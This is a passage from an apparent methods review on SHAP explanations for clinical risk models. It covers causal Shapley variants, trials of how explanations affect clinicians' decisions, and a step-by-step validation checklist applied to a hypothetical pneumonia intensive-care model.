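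Even a careful paper can give a plausible explanation that does not match its data. The sepsis study explains that blood oxygen pressure is important because poor oxygenation is a sign of severe illness. But its table shows a higher median oxygen pressure in the children who died (150 mmHg) than in the survivors (131 mmHg). Doctors may have given the sickest children more oxygen, which would fit with the finding that a ratio accounting for how much oxygen a child is breathing was similar in the two groups. If so, the model uses oxygen pressure partly as a sign of treatment.

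The discussion also links a high urea-to-creatinine ratio with poor outcomes, although the table shows a lower ratio in the children who died. Readers can catch such contradictions by comparing the direction of each SHAP effect with the raw averages. The directions can differ without there being an error, because the model adjusts for other features, but the paper should explain any difference.

Implausible findings sometimes expose real faults. The low risk predicted for patients with asthma showed that a model was dangerously unsuited to its proposed use, and the odd direction of cholesterol's contribution in the 2023 heart disease study pointed to missing values recorded as zeros.

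Carriero and colleagues conclude that explanations are a poor way to judge whether a model is credible. They are right that developers should not automatically remove a feature with an unexpected effect, but their conclusion is too strong if it means ignoring such effects. The reversed effect of age improves the model's predictions in a hospital that admits similar patients, but would make them worse in a general practice, where most patients have not been admitted.

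### Causal versions of SHAP

Some researchers have tried to build causal knowledge into the calculation. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, define the payoff for a group of features S as

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X<sub>S</sub> = x<sub>S</sub>)]

Here f is the model, and "do" means setting the features in S to the patient's values in the real world, so that anything those features cause changes too. Ordinary interventional SHAP changes only the model's inputs.

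The smoking example shows the difference. Suppose half of the background patients smoke, and the model predicts 30% for people with hypertension and 10% for everyone else. The average prediction is 19%. A smoker with hypertension has a predicted risk of 30%, which leaves 11 percentage points to explain:

| Method | Smoking | Hypertension |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional SHAP | 0 | +11 |
| Causal version, if smoking causes hypertension | +1.5 | +9.5 |
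| Causal version, if a common cause explains the correlation | 0 | +11 |

If smoking causes hypertension, making everyone smoke would raise the average prediction from 19% to 22%. Smoking therefore contributes 3 points when it comes before hypertension and nothing when it comes after, an average of 1.5. If smoking and hypertension are correlated only because of a common cause, making people smoke would not change their blood pressure. The patients, the model and the correlations are the same in both cases, so the researcher has to know from another source which one is true.

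Heskes and colleagues call a complete causal model "hardly realistic". Their method requires only a rough order of causes, plus a judgement about whether the features within each group share a common cause or influence each other. But it explains the model's predictions, not the disease, so insulin will still get credit if the model relies on it because its data don't record diabetes.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give another example of how much the choice of method matters. A patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. Both diabetes and carbohydrates raise glucose, which makes glucose a collider. With the numbers in their simulation, a patient with a glucose reading of 125 has an 81% chance of diabetes after eating 30 grams of carbohydrates, but only a 3% chance after 60 grams, because the larger breakfast explains the reading. Using this information in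 the model is correct, but a large breakfast gets a negative SHAP value, as if it protected against diabetes.

In this example, the method of Heskes and colleagues also gives breakfast a misleading negative value. The do-Shapley method measures how changing features affects the disease itself, and gives zero to both breakfast and glucose because neither causes diabetes here. Martin and Haufe's own method gives zero to breakfast but a positive value to high glucose. It intervenes only on the other features and still measures the association between glucose and diabetes. This makes it useful for finding signs of a disease, but a positive value does not mean that changing the feature would help.

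Their method needs a causal graph (a diagram of which variables cause which others) and assumes that no common cause is missing from it. It also requires two models for each pairing of a feature with a group of other features, so it quickly becomes impractical as features are added.

Software can try to work out the causal graph from the data. *Causal SHAP* (2025) does this with the PC algorithm, a standard method, and tests the approach on simulated data designed to have clear causal relationships. In a simulation of cardiovascular risk, the true value for a diet score was +0.55. Ordinary SHAP gave −0.55. The causal version gave +0.24, which has the right sign but is less than half the correct size.

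These algorithms can fail on less convenient data. In simulations by Flaxman and colleagues, effects estimated with the PC algorithm correlated only 0.16 to 0.48 with the true effects. With another algorithm, LiNGAM, the correlation was 1.00 when the data met its assumptions but 0.31 in one type of nonlinear system.

FADO, which needs no graph, did much better in most of these simulations, but it had been trained on similar artificial data. In a test on data from a real marketing experiment, the researchers added a feature that was the outcome plus noise. SHAP ranked this feature first. FADO also estimated a large effect for it and almost none for the marketing email, whose effect the experiment had measured.

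A doctor deciding on a treatment rarely needs a causal value for every feature. Van Geloven and colleagues recommend choosing the treatment in advance and estimating each patient's risk with and without it, an approach called prediction under interventions. This still requires a randomised trial or data on why doctors treated some patients and not others. To estimate the risk without the drug for the woman in the PREDICT example, researchers would have to account for her earlier hypertension and other reasons for prescribing it.

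## What explanations do to clinicians' decisions

A faulty explanation might still help a doctor, and an accurate one might still mislead her. Only experiments with clinicians can show which happens, and they measure four different outcomes:

- Liking: the cardiologist prefers to see the man's 72% risk together with its SHAP values.
- Understanding: she can say correctly what the +14 points for ST depression mean.
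- Reliance: she moves her own estimate towards 72%.
- Better decisions: she is right more often about who has the disease or who needs treatment.

Explanations benefit patients only if they improve clinicians' decisions, and a doctor can like, understand and rely on an explanation without making better decisions. Papers often overlook this distinction. Nguyen and Mittal (2026), in *Machine Learning Prediction of ICU Mortality and Length of Stay*, write that SHAP supports the "potential bedside adoption" of such models, but they tested theirs on hospital records, not with clinicians.

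### Liking and understanding

Clinicians generally like SHAP. Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, showed 15 nurses and 15 other clinicians a sepsis test's display for real cases, with and without SHAP values. All 30 preferred the display with SHAP values, and they interpreted the values correctly in 235 of 240 assessments, so clinicians can learn to read SHAP values on a well-designed screen. But they reported that SHAP had improved their understanding in all 240 assessments, including the five in which they misread the values. The study did not measure whether seeing SHAP values would have changed how they treated patients.

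People may also be rating the presentation rather than the method. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024), medical students and members of the public seemed to find another method easier to understand and more trustworthy than SHAP. Much of the difference came from a preference for text over charts. Cardiovascular professionals interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* liked SHAP best, partly because its bar charts were familiar and quick to read.

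A 2025 experiment in *npj Digital Medicine* compared predictions alone, predictions with SHAP, and predictions with SHAP and a clinical explanation among 63 surgeons and physicians deciding how much blood to order before an operation. According to *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026), explanations designed for clinicians scored higher than plain SHAP charts on acceptance, trust and usability. Those scores do not measure whether a doctor orders the right amount of blood.

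### Small rating panels

Many papers rely on much smaller groups of clinicians. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, Algeffari, Alhasson and Alharbi (2026) trained models to recognise which of 233 patients were in remission from diabetes after weight-loss surgery. Five clinicians from one institution then rated the SHAP explanations on seven questions, and the average scores were between 3.60 and 4.60.

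Five people are too few to show what clinicians in general think. Even if all five approve of a chart, the 95% interval for the share of clinicians who would approve runs from 48% to 100%, and that assumes the researchers chose the five at random.

More seriously, a panel can approve of a faulty analysis. The clinicians gave some of their highest scores to how well the SHAP ranking fitted clinical experience. But the model's inputs included current HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar) and the use of diabetes tablets, and the study's definition of remission depends on both. Inputs that partly define the outcome will naturally look like plausible predictors of it. Algeffari and colleagues acknowledge this, and when they removed the features measured at the same time as the outcome, the AUROC fell from 0.889 to 0.760.

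One of the SHAP charts may be backwards. It shows a 24% predicted chance of remission for a 27-year-old patient, which the text attributes partly to "persisting hyperglycemia". But the patient had a normal HbA1c of 5.5% and took no diabetes tablets, so they seem to have been in remission already. The average prediction on the chart is 38.5%, close to the 36.9% of patients who were not in remission, so the model may have been predicting non-remission. The clinicians did not mention this in their published comments.

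Two of the five raters said that the beeswarm plot needed explaining, and an endocrinologist warned that colleagues might mistake the size of a SHAP value for the size of a clinical effect. Algeffari and colleagues say the ratings are hypothesis-generating and not evidence of clinical benefit.

Clinicians can also rate an explanation highly because it claims too much. In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten clinicians gave SHAP overview charts 4.5 out of 5. They gave 4.2 to statements such as "Reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%", which one comment described as useful for counselling patients. But the 15% is a change in the model's output, not the effect of treatment.

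### Relying on the model

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, define trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and measure reliance by how far a model moves someone's estimate. People's attitudes predict their behaviour poorly. Barbu and colleagues cite an experiment with 223 dermatologists in which trust explained at most 24% of the variation in reliance. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes earlier research in which clinicians said they were sceptical of AI advice but followed it.

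More reliance is not always better. Suppose a doctor working alone makes the right yes/no diagnosis for 70 of 100 patients, and she and the model disagree about 30 of them. If the model is right about 80 patients overall, it must be right in 20 of the 30 disagreements. If it is right about only 60, perhaps because it came from a different hospital, it is right in 10. Her final score depends on which advice she accepts when they disagree:

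| | Accepts 50% of all advice | Accepts 80% of all advice | Accepts 80% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right about 80 patients | 75 | 78 | 84 |
| Model right about 60 patients | 65 | 62 | 74 |

An explanation that only makes the model more persuasive might raise a clinician's acceptance of all advice from 50% to 80%. This helps if the model is better than she is and does harm if it is worse. If the explanation helps her tell right advice from wrong, she does better with either model, and with the better one she outperforms what she or the model would achieve alone.

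Clinicians often accept wrong advice even when it comes with an explanation. In a thesis on predicting whether COVID-19 patients needed hospital care, Marta Orlowska showed clinicians SHAP values, another type of explanation and a directly readable model. They followed 86% of the predictions, although only half were right. If they judged each case equally often, they followed at least 72% of the wrong ones. Some clinicians might have made the same mistakes on their own, so the explanations did not necessarily cause them.

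Confidence scores shown on the screen can have a similar effect. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, tested a breast cancer tool with 28 healthcare professionals. High confidence scores greatly increased their trust but led them to rely on the tool too much, which made their diagnoses less accurate.

### Can explanations protect clinicians from a biased model?

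The largest of these experiments is a randomised trial by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. In it, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. They saw two cases without AI and then six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw explanations of the predictions.

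The explanations were heatmaps showing which parts of the X-ray the model had used. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith give the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted areas of low bone density, which is a sign of age rather than pneumonia.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and by 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, so the explanations recovered only about a fifth of the loss. This 2.2-point difference was not statistically significant, with a 95% interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The result therefore does not rule out a useful amount of protection.

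SHAP on tabular data might do better, because a long bar labelled "age" is easier to understand than a coloured patch on a rib. But pneumonia is more common in old age, so a doctor could find that bar reasonable. Jabbour and colleagues did not test SHAP on tabular data, and they used written cases instead of real patients.

### What explanations add to a prediction

A comparison between clinicians working alone and clinicians with an explained prediction cannot show whether the explanation helped, because the prediction alone could account for any improvement. Three smaller studies avoid this problem by testing predictions with and without explanations, as Jabbour and colleagues did.

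Nicolson and colleagues asked ten clinicians to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. The model's explanations compared parts of each image with parts of images it was trained on. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans using heatmaps.

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing SHAP on clinical records. Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 cases, first alone, then with a model's recommended dose, and finally with the dose and an explanation. The explanations used a method related to SHAP that also gives credit to pairs of features. The researchers measured error as the distance from the dose chosen by three specialists.

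| Study | Alone | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues, standard model | 73.0% correct | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Jabbour and colleagues, biased model | 73.0% correct | 61.7% | 63.9% |
| Neurosurgeons | 82.5% correct | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Nicolson and colleagues | 23.5 days' error | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| He and colleagues | 1.14 units' error | 1.01 | 0.89 |

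Results were slightly better with explanations in every row, but none of the studies reported a statistically significant gain over the prediction alone. There could be a benefit too small for these studies to detect. Showing that accuracy rises from 76% to 78% would take about 7,000 independent judgements in each group. But in the three smaller studies, clinicians always saw the explanations last, so practice could also account for some of the gain.

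Nicolson and colleagues' participants varied widely around the averages, and some did worse with explanations than with predictions alone. Those who said the explanations had helped them tended to have improved, but neither age nor experience predicted who would improve. Explanations also made the group slightly more confident without significantly changing its trust in the model or its reliance on it. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better to accept all its estimates, although they had not been trained for this task.

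Confidence increased in the insulin study too, from 7.18 out of 10 without help to 7.79 with the recommended dose and 8.49 with the explanation. Accuracy improved significantly only for the less experienced clinicians, and only compared with having no help.

Less experienced clinicians were also the easiest to mislead. In ten further cases, He and colleagues made the explanations nonsensical by shuffling the contributions among the features, without telling the clinicians. The benefit, measured by a score combining accuracy and confidence, shrank and in some cases became a loss, especially for the junior doctors. The same dose recommendation can therefore lead to a worse decision if the explanation beside it is wrong.

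He and colleagues had also adjusted their genuine explanations to agree with medical knowledge. In one case, the original explanation showed the combination of recent insulin and blood glucose lowering the recommended dose. The adjusted one showed it raising the dose, although the dosing model had not changed. Specialists agreed with the adjusted explanations more often. But if the original explanation had correctly shown an error in the model, the adjustment hid that error from doctors.

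### A lung cancer tool with SHAP

Prelaj, Miskovic and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, tested ordinary SHAP on tabular data. Twenty physicians, ten of them lung cancer specialists, each predicted whether immunotherapy had controlled the cancer in ten patients. They used the patient's records alone at first, then also saw the model's prediction and SHAP charts. Their accuracy rose from 57% to 65% (p = 0.04), and sensitivity for successful treatments from 72% to 87%.

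There was no test of the prediction without SHAP, so the study cannot show what SHAP added. The improvement is also less impressive than it looks. Treatment controlled the cancer in 65 of the 100 patients, so a physician who answered "yes" every time would have been right 65% of the time. The published figures allow a rough reconstruction of the 200 judgements:

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
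|---|---|---|
| Correct "yes" answers, out of 130 | 94 | 113 |
| Correct "no" answers, out of 70 | 20 | 17 |
| Total correct, out of 200 | 114 | 130 |
| Total "yes" answers | 144 | 166 |

The physicians became more accurate by answering "yes" more often, but they also became slightly worse at identifying patients whose treatment would fail. This could still be worthwhile if withholding an effective drug is the more serious mistake, but it does not show that they had learned to distinguish these patients from those whose treatment would work.

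The physicians were not much better at telling good advice from bad. They followed 74.5% of the tool's correct suggestions, but the specialists also followed 72.2% of the incorrect ones and the other physicians 63.6%. Agreement between the two groups improved from slight to moderate, as we would expect if both were following the same tool.

Some evidence is more favourable to explanations. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* describes a 2024 experiment by Prinster and others in which radiologists were more accurate with explanations of features in the patient's own image than with explanations based on typical examples. This shows that the type of explanation matters, but not that having an explanation is better than having none. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, people without medical training judged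 radiology reports more accurately when they had explanations, though doctors may gain less because they already know more.

Much of the research is too weak to establish how explanations affect clinicians' decisions. Only eight studies (15.7%) in the 2026 review of medical imaging were rated as having a low risk of bias.

### Do clinical models need explanations?

Marzyeh Ghassemi and others argued in 2021 that current explanation methods are unlikely to make decisions about individual patients safer, and that developers should focus on validating their models rigorously. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* adds that doctors may judge a model by whether its explanation matches their beliefs. Doctors already use some treatments without knowing why they work. They prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works.

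The lung cancer study is good evidence for putting validation first. Its SHAP charts agreed with established prognostic factors, such as poor general health and the spread of cancer to the liver. But the charts could not show how well the model for disease control would perform on patients from Chicago, whom the developers had kept out of training. External validation on those patients gave an AUROC of 0.55 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.62), so the model might be no better than chance there.

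Validation protects patients only if someone does it, and most of the kidney and sepsis studies reported no external validation. Trials of how models affect real decisions would be even better, but they take longer and cost more. Even a well-validated model can be wrong about a particular patient.

Explanations could be most useful when clinicians make decisions. If an explanation shows that a high predicted risk comes almost entirely from a potassium reading of 55, a doctor will suspect a missing decimal point. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a 2026 review, found that health professionals want explanations mainly to check predictions and guide decisions. *Designing AI tools to advance health equity* argues that explanations matter especially in poorer countries, where a doctor often cannot order another test or ask a specialist.

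Experiments so far provide little evidence that clinicians can use explanations to catch a model's errors. The evidence is better for developers, who used SHAP to find a data fault in the hospital study of procedure times.

Accountability is a reason to give explanations even if they do not improve accuracy. A patient who is refused an operation because of a predicted risk may want to know why, whatever the law requires. Without a reason, she cannot point out that the hospital has recorded her smoking history wrongly, and her doctor cannot properly justify the decision. But the reason she is given must be true. If a different random seed would have ranked another feature first, she has learned little about why the hospital refused her.

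In a 2019 paper, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read directly, not black boxes with post-hoc explanations. An explanation that matched a black box in every case would be equivalent to it, so a simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. Rudin also disputes that readable models have to be less accurate, particularly on tabular data with meaningful features. If a points score predicts as well as an ensemble, there is little reason to use the ensemble and accept the extra uncertainty of SHAP.

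The lung cancer study partly supports this. In its test set, neural networks using the same routine clinical data had an AUROC of 0.70 for disease control, compared with 0.71 for conventional machine learning. But the neural networks did better on the Chicago patients (0.65 compared with 0.55). A hospital therefore has to test whether choosing a simpler model reduces accuracy.

Doctors can also misread or over-trust a readable model, such as the regression that made high cholesterol look protective. The tool that the 20 lung cancer physicians used to predict disease control was itself a logistic regression. They saw SHAP charts instead of its weights and followed most of its wrong suggestions. Nobody in that study tested whether the physicians would have made better decisions if they had seen the weights.

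## How to validate an explanation before clinical use

Researchers can find many of these problems before clinicians use an explanation. They need to check each claim separately, and they should decide what counts as failure before they see the results.

| Check | Claim it tests | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Audit the data | The records mean what the researchers think they mean | Impossible values, missing-value codes stored as measurements, features recorded too late |
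| 2. Validate the model | The predictions are good enough to be worth explaining | Wrong risks near the decision threshold, or no gain over current practice |
| 3. Test fidelity | The explanation describes the model | SHAP values that miss a known answer, or text that misstates what the model does |
| 4. Refit the whole pipeline | The explanation is repeatable | Leading features or their directions that often change |
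| 5. Repeat it at another hospital | The pattern holds elsewhere | A different pattern in a model trained there |
| 6. Fit a readable model | The clinic needs a black box at all | A readable model that predicts about as well |
| 7. Test users | The explanation helps clinicians | Decisions no better than with the prediction alone |
| 8. Monitor after deployment | The model and explanation still work | Drift in inputs, calibration or SHAP values |

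None of these checks can show that an explanation describes the disease. That takes causal evidence, such as a randomised trial of a treatment that changes the feature. If a check leads the researchers to change the data or the model, they have to repeat every check with new SHAP values, because the old ones don't describe the new model.

A hypothetical team has records of 300 adults admitted to one hospital with pneumonia, 60 of whom went to intensive care within a week. The team trains XGBoost on 20 features to help doctors decide at admission who needs a monitored bed. The cross-validated AUROC is 0.84, SHAP ranks lactate (a blood marker of severe illness) first, and the team calls the model transparent in its draft paper.

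### Auditing the data

The team lists every feature's source, unit, range and share of missing values, separately for each site and each outcome. Such a list would have exposed the cholesterol values of zero in the 2023 heart disease study. The team also needs to know when staff recorded each value. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), a tool for judging the quality of prediction studies, includes a question about whether every feature was available when doctors would use the model.

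In this study, lactate was not always available. Timestamps show that 24 patients had their first lactate test only after they reached intensive care.

| | With a lactate result | Of these, went to intensive care | Without a result | Of these, went to intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 180 | 57 (32%) | 120 | 3 (2.5%) |
| Late results removed | 156 | 33 (21%) | 144 | 27 (19%) |

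In the original data, the presence of a lactate result, regardless of its value, predicts intensive care with an AUROC of 0.72. Removing the late results reduces this to 0.52, which is close to chance. When the team retrains the model, its AUROC falls from 0.84 to 0.80. Lactate drops to sixth place, and respiratory rate, urea and oxygen saturation rank highest.

The team can check whether the model relies on which values were recorded, for all features at once, by replacing every value with "recorded" or "missing" and retraining the model. If the retrained model still predicts well, part of the original model's performance probably comes from doctors' decisions about whom to test.

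Moons and colleagues also ask whether the people who assessed the outcome knew the features. Here they did, because doctors consider respiratory rate when they decide who needs intensive care. The high rank of respiratory rate therefore partly reflects the hospital's admission policy. This problem has no easy solution, so the paper has to report it as a limitation.

### Validating the model

Collins and colleagues require authors to justify their sample size but do not set a minimum. In 2019, Richard Riley and others published a widely used formula for the sample size needed to limit overfitting. It aims for a model whose log-odds should need to shrink by no more than about 10% to fit new patients. For a logistic regression with 20 features, an event rate of 20% and a true AUROC of 0.80, the formula gives a minimum of nearly 900 patients. At the same event rate and AUROC, 300 patients are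 enough for about six features. Tree ensembles usually need more data than regressions.

The small number of events also makes the accuracy figures imprecise. With 60 events, an AUROC of 0.80 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.73 to 0.87. If the team had set aside 30% of the patients for testing, the test set would have had only 18 events and the interval would have been 0.67 to 0.93. Cross-validation or a bootstrap is better at this size because it uses every patient for testing.

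Calibration matters most near the risk at which doctors would act. *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong* (Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing it there as well as over the whole range. Suppose doctors would choose a monitored bed at a risk of 20% or more, and 50 patients have predicted risks between 15% and 25%. Even if each patient's true risk is 20%, anywhere from 5 to 15 of them could go to intensive care by chance. With so few patients near the threshold, a validation study can detect only large calibration errors there.

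To find out whether the model would improve decisions, the team calculates its net benefit:

TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of patients the model correctly flags, FP is the number of false alarms, n is the number of patients, and t is the threshold. At a threshold of 20%, t/(1 − t) is 0.25, so finding one patient who needs intensive care is worth four false alarms.

| | Correctly flagged | False alarms | Net benefit |
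|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost model | 42 | 60 | 0.09 |
| Hospital's existing score | 40 | 64 | 0.08 |
| Flag everyone | 60 | 240 | 0 |

The model's advantage over the existing score is 0.01, equivalent to finding one more patient in every 100 with no extra false alarms. With only 300 patients, that difference could easily be due to chance.

The team has no patients from another hospital, so it cannot validate the model externally. A hospital considering the model should stop here, however good the explanation looks. The team can still examine the explanation as research.

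### Testing fidelity

The simplest test of fidelity is to add each patient's SHAP values to the average prediction. The total should equal the model's output for that patient. If it doesn't, the software may be using an older version of the model or calculating SHAP values in log-odds while the chart is labelled in probabilities. The team should also confirm that positive SHAP values mean a higher predicted risk of intensive care, since some published charts appear to reverse the direction.

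A better test uses a model for which the team knows the right answer. Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu (2023), in *Explainable AI for clinical risk prediction*, recommend synthetic datasets for this purpose. For example, the team can build a small tree that outputs 1 for patients with both a respiratory rate above 25 and a urea above 7, and 0 for everyone else. Suppose 30% of the background patients have the high respiratory rate, 40% have the high urea and 18% have both. The correct SHAP values for a patient with both depend on the version of SHAP:

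| Version | Respiratory rate | Urea |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Conditional | 0.485 | 0.335 |
| TreeSHAP without background data, if the tree splits on respiratory rate first | 0.56 | 0.26 |

Each of the three pairs adds up to 0.82, the difference between this patient's output of 1 and the average of 0.18. The test catches calculation errors and shows which version the software uses, a detail many papers leave out. The interventional version should give zero to any feature the tree ignores.

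The team can also test the whole pipeline by keeping the real features of its 300 patients and simulating outcomes from a known rule. If the pipeline often fails to rank the features in that rule at the top, 300 patients are too few for the ranking to be informative, even if the SHAP software works correctly.

The next test is to change a feature and run the model again. *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology* includes such perturbation tests in its framework for evaluating explanations. Suppose one patient has a predicted risk of 55%, the average is 20%, and a respiratory rate of 30 has a SHAP value of +15 percentage points. When the team changes the rate to 18, the prediction falls to 47%. The team can then report that SHAP assigns 15 of the 35 points above the average to respiratory rate, but not that a normal rate would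 lower the prediction by 15 points. If doctors want to know the effect of the change, the team should report the 8-point drop.

A shuffled-outcome control shows how large SHAP values get by chance. The team assigns the 60 events to patients at random, retrains the model and records the largest mean absolute SHAP value among the 20 features, repeating this 200 times. Suppose the largest value is below 0.35 in 95% of the runs, so the limit is set at 0.35. In the real model, respiratory rate scores 0.62, urea 0.48, oxygen saturation 0.41 and age 0.33, so only the first three are above the limit. The limit is based on the largest value from each run because, with a separate 95% limit for each feature, one in 20 useless features would pass on average.

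The AUROC should also fall to about 0.5 when the outcomes are random. If it stays well above that, information about the test patients is leaking into training. If the SHAP chart looks much the same with real and random outcomes, it is weak evidence of what the model learned from the real ones.

*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026) warns that running several explanation methods and publishing the one that makes the most medical sense introduces confirmation bias and defeats the purpose of using explanations as an audit. If SHAP and another method disagree, the team should find out whether the two methods measure different things. If they don't, the team should report the disagreement.

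### Refitting the whole pipeline

Riley and colleagues recommend at least 200 resamples when researchers refit a model on bootstrap samples to measure how stable its predictions are. Researchers can easily extend this to explanations by using each refitted model to calculate SHAP values for every original patient, with the same background data throughout.

Each refit has to repeat imputation (filling in missing values), feature selection and the tuning of the model's settings. Moons and colleagues include a question on this point. Zhang and colleagues advise splitting the data first and then imputing separately in each part. Learning the imputation rule from the training patients and applying it to the test patients would be closer to clinical practice, since a real patient arrives alone. When the team uses cross-validation to tune a model on a resample, it should keep all copies of a patient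 in the same fold, or it will choose settings that overfit.

Zhang and colleagues propose that a model should fail if its most influential features have unstable ranks or inconsistent directions, but they give no numerical limits. There is no accepted standard, so the team sets its own in advance. A feature must be in the top three in at least 80% of the refitted models and have the same direction in at least 95%. The results are:

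| Feature | In the top three | Same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Respiratory rate | 94% | 100% |
| Urea | 66% | 96% |
| Oxygen saturation | 59% | 93% |

Only respiratory rate passes both tests. Urea has a consistent direction but not a reliable rank, and oxygen saturation fails both.

Explanations for individual patients are less stable. For the patient with a predicted risk of 55%, the middle 95% of predictions from the refitted models range from 24% to 82%, and respiratory rate is the leading feature in only 46% of the models. If most patients have results like these, the team should not show doctors a SHAP chart for each patient.

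Zhang and colleagues also want to fail any model whose explanations depend mostly on features with no plausible mechanism. This is too strict as an automatic rule. The reversed effect of age in the kidney disease simulation was medically implausible but correctly described the hospital's patients. An implausible feature is a reason to return to the data audit.

### Another hospital and a simpler model

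The team can repeat an explanation at another hospital in two ways. It can calculate SHAP values for the finished model on the new hospital's patients, which shows how the model behaves there. Or it can train a new model on those patients and compare its explanation with the original, which shows whether the same pattern appears in independent data.

The SHAP ranking of a finished model can change when the model is applied to different patients. Suppose a model adds 0.10 to the log-odds for each extra breath per minute, and respiratory rate is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 6 at one hospital and 3 at another. With each hospital's own patients as background, the mean absolute SHAP value for respiratory rate is about 0.48 at the first hospital and 0.24 at the second. The value is lower at the second hospital because respiratory rate varies less there, which does not mean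 that the model is wrong. Calibration at the second hospital is a better guide to whether the model works there.

If respiratory rate ranks low in a model trained at the second hospital, or shifts predictions in the opposite direction, the team should stop presenting respiratory rate as a general predictor of severe pneumonia. The original explanation can still describe the original model correctly.

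Zhang and colleagues note that privacy rules and national policies make it hard to collect data from several hospitals. The second hospital can avoid sharing records by running the team's code itself and sending back only the summary results.

The team can use its existing data to compare its model with one that people can read directly. Mesinovic and colleagues ask whether a simpler model could perform similarly. In a 2019 review of clinical prediction models, cited by Collins and colleagues, Christodoulou and others found no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression.

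Some readable alternatives to logistic regression allow for curved effects. *Medical Heuristic Learning* (2026) lists several, including generalized additive models and explainable boosting machines. An additive model has a separate curve for each feature and adds up the curves' heights, so a reader can see directly that risk rises at both low and high potassium. On the model's own scale, the interventional SHAP value of a feature is the height of its curve at the patient's value minus the average height, so SHAP adds almost nothing to such a model.

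The team should test both models on the same patients and report a 95% interval for the difference in AUROC. Suppose a six-feature regression has an AUROC of 0.79 and XGBoost scores 0.01 higher, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.05. The team then has no clear reason to prefer XGBoost, but the study is too small to rule out a useful advantage.

### Users and monitoring

A test with clinicians needs to compare three conditions: the patient's records alone, the records with a prediction, and the records with a prediction and an explanation. The cases should include some wrong predictions, and the order of the conditions should be random, so that improvement from practice isn't mistaken for a benefit of the explanation. The explanation fails if decisions are no better than with the prediction alone, or if clinicians accept more of the wrong predictions.

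Such a test needs about 1,100 independent judgements in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 75% to 80% correct. Twenty-two clinicians who each judged 50 cases per condition would reach that number, but judgements by the same person are not independent, so more would be needed.

Monitoring has to continue as long as the hospital uses the model. Cabitza and colleagues note that changes in clinical practice, laboratory equipment and patient populations can quickly reduce a model's accuracy. If the hospital admits 50 patients with pneumonia a month and ten go to intensive care, the 95% interval for the AUROC is about ±0.17 with one month of data and ±0.05 with a year. The hospital can check the inputs much sooner, since a sudden change in the average urea or the share of missing values is often visible within weeks.

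SHAP values can help with monitoring too, if the background data stay fixed. A change of units in the laboratory would probably show up as a jump in the SHAP values for urea. But a new treatment that made high urea less dangerous would not show up, because SHAP values for an unchanged model do not use patients' outcomes. Only tests of accuracy and calibration can detect such a change. If the hospital updates the model, it needs to repeat the checks on the explanation.

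### What the 300 patients can support

| Claim | Could the study support it? |
|---|---|
| The explanation describes the model | Yes, for the stated version of SHAP, scale and background data |
| The explanation is repeatable | Partly: respiratory rate reliably ranks high among similar patients, but the rest of the ranking and the individual explanations are unstable |
| The explanation describes the disease | No: doctors used respiratory rate to decide on the outcome, and nothing in the design separates causes from correlations |
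| The explanation helps clinicians | No: nobody tested it with clinicians |
| The model and explanation are ready for use | No: there are too few events and no external validation |

The study is still publishable if the paper limits itself to what it tested. The methods section could read:

> We calculated interventional SHAP values for the final XGBoost model in log-odds, with all 300 patients as background data. We checked the software against a tree with known SHAP values. We shuffled the outcomes and retrained the model 200 times. Each time, we recorded the largest mean absolute SHAP value of any feature, and we used the 95th percentile of these values as the threshold for every feature. To measure stability, we repeated imputation, feature selection, tuning and training on 200 bootstrap resamples of patients. We report how often each feature ranked in the top three, how often its direction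 agreed with the original model, and how much each patient's SHAP values varied. We set the failure criteria before the analysis.

The limitations section could read:

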